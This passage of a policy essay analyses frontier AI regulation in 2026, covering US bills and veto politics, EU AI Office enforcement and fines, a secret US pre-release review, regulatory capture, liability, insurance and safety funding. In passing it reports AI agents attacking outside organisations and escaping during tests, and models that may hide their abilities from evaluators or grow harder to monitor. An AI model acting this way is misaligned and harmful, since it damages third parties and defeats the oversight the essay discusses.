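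The argument is reasonable for AI laws in general but weak for frontier laws. Small businesses don't train models with 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act share most of their definitions almost word for word, so a company that complies with one has already done much of what the other requires. Both also allow the state to accept a federal incident reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

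Preemption could also leave a gap. The FRONTIER Act would give companies a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, so if existing state duties lapsed on the first day, the country would have weaker rules for that year. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit quoted by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked for state laws to remain until their replacements are ready. This change should be easy to make.

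On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new, bigger version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal law would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws qualify. For example, a state might demand faster incident reports than the federal law but define incidents more narrowly. Courts would probably have to compare the laws duty by duty.

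A floor is still the better choice while so little is known about which rules work, though it removes the industry's main reason to support the bill and may lose Republican votes. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### Counting votes after the election

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of the US Congress from January 2027, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The issue of AI helped them. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though some of them may have cared more about electricity bills than dangerous models.

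A simple majority can pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end it. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override the veto, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

| | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed, if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
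| **End debate in the Senate** | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| **Override a veto in the Senate** | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| **Override a veto in the House** | 290 | At least 259 | At most 31 of at least 173 |

A binding AI law could probably win the votes of four Republican senators. 80,000 Hours' *The Congress that could decide AI* points out that several have already pushed for action on AI. But overriding a veto would require a quarter of Senate Republicans and nearly a fifth of House Republicans to vote against their own president. In a survey cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, but such a small majority of a party's voters seldom persuades its senators to defy a president.

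One way around the problem is to attach AI rules to a bill the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. As of 1 December, the AI proposals Lau and colleagues reported for this year's bill concerned chip exports. One would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. These might slow Chinese companies, but they wouldn't require any American company to test a model or report an incident. 80,000 Hours suggests using such bills to fund CAISI properly, which seems more achievable than adding a whole system of regulation.

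Members also have many plans for the new Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several:

- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain the technical means to shut down their systems, and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- Senator Mark Warner wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models.
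- Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require prompt reports of lost control over agents and of unsafe recursive self-improvement.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

Of these proposals, the kill switch has the best chance of passing, because it is easy to explain and doesn't stop anyone from releasing a product. The ban would almost certainly face a veto. Hearings don't need the president's signature, and from January Democratic committee chairs can call executives to testify under oath about tests their companies never published. Such hearings would give Congress information but no new authority over the companies.

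### Too early or too late

In 2023 some of the people most worried about AI wanted governments to hold off on regulation. They argued that nobody knew what the most important dangers would look like in practice, and that governments find it harder than companies to drop a rule that no longer makes sense. They also feared that governments would care more about beating other countries than about dangers to everyone. They thought governments should hire experts, fund research and keep their options open.

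Amodei writes in his June essay that he had similar doubts, because a law written in 2023 or 2024 risked creating pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, to gather evidence for better ones. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and that Congress is too slow. It can take several years to act, and he writes that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a data centre full of geniuses in that time.

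SB 53 partly supports the case for waiting to legislate. California's lawmakers wrote it before anyone had seen a swarm of AI agents attack a company without hurting people, and its definition of an incident probably misses many such attacks because it includes an injury requirement. But the law also gave later lawmakers a text to improve. A year later, the FRONTIER Act's drafters started from much the same definition and removed the injury requirement.

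Early AI rules seem easier to remove so far than was feared. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, and Colorado replaced its law before any court forced it to. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. All of these changes delayed or weakened duties, and governments have not yet shown that they can tighten early AI rules as quickly as they have relaxed them.

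The worry about competition has proved more accurate. The White House justified its campaign against state AI laws largely by arguing that America needs to stay ahead in AI.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors every year. Members of Congress are now proposing both requirements. If California had adopted them in 2024, companies and auditors would have had nearly two years to prepare before the incidents of summer 2026.

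Amodei's complaint about speed is accurate for Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows two committee referrals on the day the bill was introduced and no later action by early September. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if a new version became law on 1 July 2027 with the same deadlines, companies could wait until 1 July 2028, almost two years after the attack on Hugging Face, to publish their frameworks and hire their auditors.

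State legislatures can be much faster. SB 53 took effect less than a year after it was proposed. The main obstacles in Washington are the veto and the dispute over preemption, and neither is a reason for a state or another country to wait.

80,000 Hours expects that only another shock, at least as alarming as the summer's incidents, will change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override a veto. It therefore wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think. It predicts that after a shock, furious voters will want simple slogans, and many of the legislators debating the laws will know little about AI.

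Australia's experience supports this advice. On 12 October, a parliamentary committee sent the prime minister a letter with early recommendations. Four weeks later, ministers announced six duties in response to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into a government health website, and all six reflected the letter. Without it, ministers might have taken months to agree on a list, or announced a worse one.

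Drafting early is also risky, because a law written with the last incident in mind may fit the next one badly. A bill designed after the Hugging Face incident might do little to help in a pandemic caused by a model's advice. Short time limits, like those on the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, would reduce the harm from such mistakes. The act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing it would require a new finding.

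People drafting laws in advance should focus on the details that Australia has left open: which companies are covered, what counts as an incident and how large the penalties are. Politicians can agree in a week that companies must report incidents, but a few words in the definition of an incident can exclude a lot, as SB 53 shows.

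## Enforcing the rules and stopping a release

Suppose a company leaves a failed test out of a safety report that the law requires. A regulator could ask for the results, inspect the model, order the company to fix the fault, fine it, or keep the model off the market. Each step hurts the company more than the one before, so each needs stronger evidence. A regulator that can only ask may never get an answer from a company with something to hide, and one that can only ban models will rarely act, because a ban is too harsh a punishment for an incomplete report.

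The EU has given all five powers to one body. In the US, several authorities hold parts of them, and the UK has few that apply to frontier models.

| | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask** | The Commission's AI Office, with fines for false or missing answers | States can demand the reports their laws require, and the federal government relies on cooperation | AISI, by agreement |
| **Inspect** | The AI Office, with access to the model | A review led by the National Security Agency (NSA), officially voluntary | AISI, by agreement |
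| **Order a change** | The Commission | No general federal power over models | No power designed for frontier models |
| **Fine** | The Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | State attorneys general, through the courts, up to $1 million per violation in California | Existing regulators, for breaches of laws on data or online safety |
| **Stop** | The Commission, for the EU market | No general power, but the administration used export controls in 2026 | No power designed for frontier models |

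Britain has still done better than this table suggests. In May 2026 its AISI was the only public body to have tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about the model without getting access, although OpenAI had offered it access to a different model. Until a regulator's legal powers take effect, a skilled tester that companies trust can learn more than the regulator can.

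### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers designed to escalate. The office first demands documents. If these aren't enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the company to comply with the law, reduce a risk or, in the worst case, withdraw the model. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

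The office can demand more access than OpenAI has given the evaluators in its pilots. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that employees have. They can also make the company turn off any logging of what they do. This is useful because a company that saw the government's tests could train its next model to pass them.

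The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the Commission finds, on a first look, that the company has broken the Act. Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

The emergency power does not apply when a company has followed every rule but still missed a danger in its model. The Commission would then have to use its ordinary power to require measures against a serious systemic risk, and that process may begin with talks.

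A bigger gap concerns unreleased models. The summer's attacks happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) say this exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. The Commission could argue that a company's duty to manage the risks of a model already on sale also applies when the company tests that model again. That argument wouldn't cover a new model that has only run inside the company. A power to stop releases also does little about an agent that escapes before release.

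### How much the fine would hurt

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A company with a turnover of €20 billion can therefore be fined up to €600 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. This makes sense for start-ups with dangerous models and few sales.

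For larger companies, the maximum fine equals about 11 days of sales. A company that gained more than that by skipping a month of tests would profit even if the fine were certain. If it expected a 50% chance of the maximum fine, a gain worth six days of sales would make skipping the tests profitable on average.

The maximum fine is also based on turnover from the preceding financial year, which favours companies that grow quickly. If a company's turnover rose from €5 billion to €20 billion, its maximum fine would stay at €150 million until the next financial year.

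Losing access to the EU market could cost much more. If a company with a turnover of €20 billion earned a fifth of it in the EU, three months without those sales would cost it €1 billion. The threat of withdrawal is therefore probably a better deterrent than the fine, provided companies believe the Commission would carry it out.

Legal commentators disagree about the maximum fine for withholding information. Christoph gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 3% or €15 million and attributes the lower figures to a separate article about AI systems. Mondaq is right, because Article 101 of the Act lists ignored requests and refused access alongside other breaches, all with the same maximum. Having the same maximum is sensible, since a lower fine for withholding information would give a company a reason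 to hide a serious breach.

### The Commission's first four months

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had already received them. Some questions covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Other questions went to companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

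Mondaq describes the requests to model providers as legally binding, although each document had the title "Simple request for information". For AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request, but they risk a fine if they answer falsely.

OpenAI and Anthropic attracted the most attention. Constantin relays a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating both companies over their agents' attacks on outside organisations, though her own publication hadn't verified it. The companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming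 harder to monitor.

These are good questions, but asking them is still only the mildest enforcement step. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urge the EU to use its full range of enforcement powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify it.

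The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines will take years. The DSA's main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. It fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million in July 2026, almost three years after the duties began. If a frontier AI case took that long, the company would probably have replaced the model several times before the case ended. The AI Office should therefore inspect models and use interim orders early, and treat fines mainly as a way to deter future violations.

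The DSA gives the Commission a second way to pressure OpenAI. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August, after it passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with extra duties, such as removing illegal content and protecting minors. If it doesn't, it risks fines of up to 6% of global revenue. These duties concern what users see, so they would do little to stop an agent from escaping during a test.

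### A voluntary review in the United States

The American review began as a response to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in April 2026. Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump was ready to sign an order in late May but abruptly postponed it. He signed a nearly identical version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

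Under the procedure described in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), a developer offers a model to the government, which uses secret benchmarks to assess the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model passes a secret threshold, the director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, designates it a "covered frontier model". The government then gets up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners". These partners, whom the government helps choose, can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure with the model before attackers can use it.

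The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) notes that the executive order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. A president couldn't create a general licensing system by order anyway, because that would need a law from Congress.

The review is narrow because the secret benchmarks measure cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might never qualify for review. The order also limits the government to 30 days of access before trusted partners get the model, but it sets no limit on how long the partners can have it before the public does.

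Thirty days is enough to run existing tests. But AISI's hardest cyber range took five months to build, so a government that starts designing its tests when a model arrives will run out of time.

### Fable goes offline and GPT-5.6 waits

The administration soon went further than its own order. In June it used an export-control order to take Anthropic's frontier models, including its newest, Fable, offline for 19 days. Export controls normally restrict what foreigners can receive, but American customers lost access too. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that customers learned without warning that the government could switch off a critical supplier. There were no published criteria for the shutdown and no defined process for restoring access.

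OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of US companies, at the government's request. The restriction lasted two weeks. By early August, roughly 100 organisations had early access to models under the process, but the government hadn't published how it chose those organisations.

OpenAI could probably have refused, since participation was officially voluntary. But the government had just taken a competitor's product offline. De Mooy thinks companies complied because they calculated that resisting would hurt them more. A voluntary review works much like a licence when the government can punish a company that declines it.

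The framework was due at the beginning of August, 60 days after the order, and the White House said it would keep the framework secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 13 October. Outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, or whether companies could still share those models with foreign governments. AISI depends on such sharing, so the secrecy is a problem for British testing too.

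### Review by published rules or by discretion

There is a good case for some kind of review before release. Even De Mooy, who criticises the secrecy at length, considers it reasonable in principle, because governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. A review gives defenders time to repair the weaknesses a new model can find. The case is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

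The objection is that an approval without published criteria isn't a rule, because a company can't prepare for a test without knowing what counts as passing. *What Should Be Done*, a post on the blog Hyperdimensional by a former White House AI adviser who stresses that he isn't speaking for OpenAI, argues that officials didn't know what would make them comfortable with a release. He expected them to keep refusing until they had a standard. This was too pessimistic, as Fable came back and GPT-5.6's restrictions ended within weeks. But it's unclear why either happened, and the companies learned little about what to do next time.

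Delay is also expensive because, according to the same post, companies earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts three months and sales are even, a 19-day shutdown loses 21% of the period's sales and a 30-day delay loses 33%. The post also argues that companies improve their safeguards by watching how people use a model, which they can't do while it is offline. This is true of ordinary misuse, but it is a poor reason to release a model that might help someone cause a disaster before the company notices.

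The most serious danger is favouritism. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that officials could use the process against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Nobody has shown that this dispute influenced the Fable decision. But the government published no criteria to check the decision against, so it couldn't easily disprove the suspicion even if its reasons were good.

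Stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall too fast, at a level fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people wrote this rule while they were calm, so that nobody has to make the decision during a panic. An AI rule could similarly require a review of, for example, any model that completes a long attack on a defended network without human help.

A government can publish the threshold without publishing its tests. Export-control rules for encryption have long included public limits, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy proposes the same division for AI. She also wants a fixed maximum period, written reasons, a right of appeal and annual statistics on how many models the government reviewed and what it decided.

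Her most contentious proposal would let a company release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to restrict it. This could let a dangerous model through if the reviewers are understaffed or the company answers their questions slowly. The proposal would work better if the review period paused while the company owed the government information. But the default is right, because without it an agency could block a model indefinitely without giving a reason. The FRONTIER Act's short emergency orders would supply the specific power the system needs.

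### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

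The announcement doesn't give the force the power to approve or block models. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. That period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The force will also examine how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, but its recommendations are to rely on existing legal authorities. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director still decides which models count as covered. The process for a company with a new model therefore seems much the same as it was in the summer: the company offers the model to the government, waits for an assessment against criteria it may not know, and negotiates who gets access first.

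Clayton could improve this quickly, without a new law, by publishing the categories of capability that trigger a review. But he has given little sign that he wants stricter rules. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he rejects a pause and believes existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. He compares AI to aviation, where he says the government promoted the industry and safety at the same time. The comparison supports stronger rules than he proposes, because a manufacturer can't sell a new airliner in the US until a regulator has certified the design.

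### Regulators without enough experts

A regulator needs people who understand frontier models well enough to notice a misleading answer. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds.

The office wrote to more than 30 companies, but the unit's forty people may be enough to question only a few. METR sent a team of six to inspect a model at Anthropic. If the office sent out six teams of that size, only a few people would be left to read the other companies' answers. The office's work is also growing, because the EU has made it responsible for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise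 general-purpose models by 2030. Models are improving so quickly that this may be too late.

Outside experts and whistleblowers can help regulators enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent scientists, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and a secure channel for whistleblowers. The channel may be the most efficient of these, since one employee who knows about a hidden test result can save investigators months of work.

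The office can also appoint independent evaluators, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically exclude an evaluator, but they count against Apollo and Transluce, which are working inside OpenAI. So the evaluators with the most recent experience of frontier models are often the hardest to appoint. The EU could avoid part of this problem by paying some evaluators to work only for public bodies.

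The US government, by contrast, has driven away expertise it already had, including CAISI's director. The Hyperdimensional post adds that the centre's remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos and couldn't talk to other agencies. The post was written by someone who worked in this administration and says he knows nobody in it with frontier AI experience. That is one person's impression, and the NSA has plenty of experts on cyberattacks, but their expertise is different from knowing how a model might hide its abilities during a test.

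### Regulators that serve the industry

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator puts the interests of the companies it oversees ahead of the public's. It can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on the companies for information, hope to work for them later, or hear from them far more often than from anyone else.

Lack of expertise makes capture more likely. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 70% of new PhDs in AI go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. A regulator with few experts has to ask those companies what is dangerous and what is practical. Hatheway also notes that CAISI described itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a description that doesn't suit a body meant to examine the industry's products.

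There is some evidence of industry influence on Executive Order 14409. The White House considered having a working group of executives and officials design the review. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days of access, and the signed order cut this to 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted 14 days. An early draft would also have made the review compulsory.

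These changes don't prove capture. Thirty days might be a fair compromise, and the companies didn't get all they asked for. The Fable shutdown is even harder to explain as the work of a captured government, since it cost one of the biggest AI companies 19 days of sales. But a government can be lenient with an industry and still punish one company in it, and that company's rivals may benefit. The secret list of organisations with early access also makes favouritism possible, because a place on it is valuable and outsiders can't check who got one as a favour.

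The Commission has better protection on paper, because it must consider shared ownership, staff and contracts when it appoints an expert, and experts must declare their interests. It is more exposed when it negotiates commitments, because an official can accept a vague promise from a company, close the case and claim a success without having changed anything. The Commission should therefore publish each commitment with a date and a measure that an outsider can check. It also faces political pressure from Washington, which accuses the EU of targeting American companies unfairly. That pressure could weaken enforcement even if the AI Office's staff were completely independent of the industry.

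### Lawsuits and insurance

Courts and insurers usually act after harm has happened, but the prospect of paying can make a company careful beforehand. Someone who sues a developer may argue that it was careless or that its product was defective. For the second argument, it matters whether the law counts software as a product.

A mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about defects in its design, and declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

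The case is a limited guide to harm from frontier models because the victim had used the app himself and his mother could point to particular conversations. If someone else's AI agent disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital would have no contract with the developer and might struggle to prove which agent did the damage. American courts also often refuse compensation for purely financial losses when the person suing had no contract with the company.

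European law is becoming more favourable to victims. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised directive on product liability that explicitly includes software. Under it, an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Judges can order companies to disclose evidence, which matters a great deal when the evidence is inside a model. The directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data, but not a business's financial losses.

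Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $500 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the danger would be a bargain for society, but the company would lose money by buying it.

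Insurance could narrow this gap if insurers charged careless companies more, as they do dangerous drivers. But some insurers would rather avoid the risk. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by the firm Verisk, to general business liability policies. The exclusions are optional, so some businesses may have cover while others don't. A few insurers, including Munich Re, sell separate policies for AI that performs worse than promised. These help a company whose model makes expensive mistakes, but they aren't designed for an AI disaster that affects thousands of organisations.

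Insurers have good reason to be cautious. House fires mostly happen one at a time, so premiums from many houses can pay for the few that burn. But a fault in a widely used AI model could hurt thousands of policyholders on the same day.

American nuclear reactor operators must buy a fixed amount of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all of them contribute to a shared fund up to a legal limit. A law could require the same of companies that train frontier models. The fund might still be too small for the worst disasters, but each company would have a financial reason to care whether its competitors were testing their models properly.

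## Funding safety work

Fines and lawsuits give an AI company a reason to prevent harm, but they don't fund outside research into how to do it. Much of that research is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models would cost $30 million to develop, and would be worth $10 million to each of six AI companies and $200 million to everyone else. Society would gain $230 million overall, but a company that paid for the method alone would lose $20 million. If the six companies split the cost, each would gain $5 million, but any one of them would gain $10 million if the other five paid for it.

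Companies pay for safety research that improves their products, but policy research rarely has a paying customer. GovAI, which is funded by donors, studied what tests of AI models imply about bioterrorism. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the study estimated that if AI made an extra 10% of science graduates able to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. The estimate is very uncertain, but any government can use it for free.

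Outside scrutiny is even harder to sell, because the most obvious buyer is the company under examination.

### Who pays instead

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to AI safety at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. These commitments can be spent over several years. Its $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years.

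The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists ten other philanthropic funders. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, including Coefficient Giving, though it counts some money twice. Many of the figures are informed guesses. For example, its 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is double the growth in the group's published total over the first half of that year.

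The totals also depend on what counts as safety work. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, uses a strict definition and starts from only $220 million for 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $12 million in 2024 to technical projects on oversight and alignment (finding ways to make AI systems do what people intend). Open Philanthropy's own figure for all its AI safety work that year was 14 times as large.

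| Who pays | Latest yearly figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient Giving** | $351m in 2025, over $1bn expected in 2026 | Its own count of commitments |
| **Ten other philanthropic funders** | About $150m in 2025, $800m expected in 2026 | The bulletin's mix of published grants, announcements and guesses |
| **UK government, through AISI** | About £66m | Annual budget |
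| **US government, through CAISSI** | $10m, or about $15m with a loan | Money from Congress |
| **AI companies, on their own safety teams** | No reliable total | Companies don't report this spending separately |

AISI's yearly budget is roughly one eight-thousandth of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times. The comparison is rough because the companies are buying chips and buildings that will last for years and also run ordinary cloud services, while AISI's budget covers one year of one institute's work. Testing also doesn't need to grow in proportion to data centres, since many tests cost the same whether a thousand people use a model or a billion. All the philanthropic money expected for 2026 would be about one four-hundredth of the companies' investment.

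### What Britain is buying

The UK government increased its spending in autumn 2026. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the industry association techUK, puts the whole AI package at more than £700 million.

| Purpose | Amount | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| **Security** | Over £415m | £165m for biosecurity, £120m for AISI, £70m for a centre that finds weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60m for AI cyber defences |
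| **British AI industry** | £140m, plus £18m–20m for a chip-design academy | £60m to invest in companies, £80m to buy research and development |
| **Growth and adoption** | Over £120m | £60m for cross-government projects, £30m for local partnerships, £23m for research on AI's economic effects, £15m for a prize |

Official and industry lists of the funding differ in places. HM Treasury lists £60 million for buying research and development, not the £80 million given in an industry list. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also mentions £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate rogue AI agents, but techUK leaves this funding out.

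AISI gets about 17% of the package. Most of the other security money will help the country defend itself against cyberattacks and disease. This is a sensible use of taxes, because a hospital can't buy its own early warning of a pandemic. But neither the Treasury's list nor techUK's includes a dedicated fund for independent alignment research, although AISI could spend some of its new money on this.

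The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a new laboratory, which will also get up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those credits are worth less than cash, because the laboratory can spend them only on the companies' products, at prices the companies set. The credits also make the laboratory dependent on the two companies from the start, though this matters less for a body that looks for dangerous diseases than it would for one that judges the companies' models.

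### Finding a gap and choosing how to fill it

A funder should first ask what would happen without its money. If there is an 80% chance that another donor would have paid for a $1 million project, the grant adds only $200,000 of work on average, though it may free the other donor's money for something else. The AI Security Institute asks applicants to its Challenge Fund for research that wouldn't otherwise happen (*Grants*).

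Private funders can also create an organisation to fill a gap. Resolution, a new research group, argued that alignment research had no large organisation focused on theory, and that AI companies were neglecting promising theoretical ideas because they relied mostly on experiments. Coefficient Giving agreed and became its first funder.

| Method | When it works best | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
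| **Grant** | Nobody can predict the result | The funder pays even if the research fails | AISI's Alignment Project |
| **Prize** | The goal is clear but the best method isn't | Small teams can't afford to work unpaid | Britain's £15m AI prize, which starts with health |
| **Contract** | The funder knows what it needs | The recipient answers the funder's questions instead of its own | Britain's research procurement, which includes AI security |
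| **New institution** | No existing organisation can do the work | It is hard to close if it disappoints | Resolution |

### A public programme: the Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 and gave researchers until 10 September to apply, according to the timetable in its *How to apply*. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 AISI announced 60 grants of between £50,000 and £1 million.

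The fund began with about £15 million. During the selection, Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. Existing and new backers then brought the total to £27 million. This was close to what he had wanted, but AISI funded only 60 projects. Either some proposals looked worse on closer reading, or the projects cost more than he had expected.

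The UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second funding round would open in summer 2026. By August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. A university can't hire researchers based on a funding round that may not happen, so governments that want to build up a field should commit to several rounds at the start.

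There is also a possible conflict of interest. One of the 60 recipients is LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. LawZero is trying to build an AI system whose reasoning people can easily inspect, and it may well have deserved the money. But neither announcement states whether Bengio stayed out of the decision, though one sentence would have been enough to clarify this.

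### A private programme: Coefficient Giving and Resolution

Irving now leads Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The full grant is worth about £120 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's total. It was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, whereas the Alignment Project took more than five months from the application deadline to the announcement.

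Coefficient Giving has deliberately sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute.

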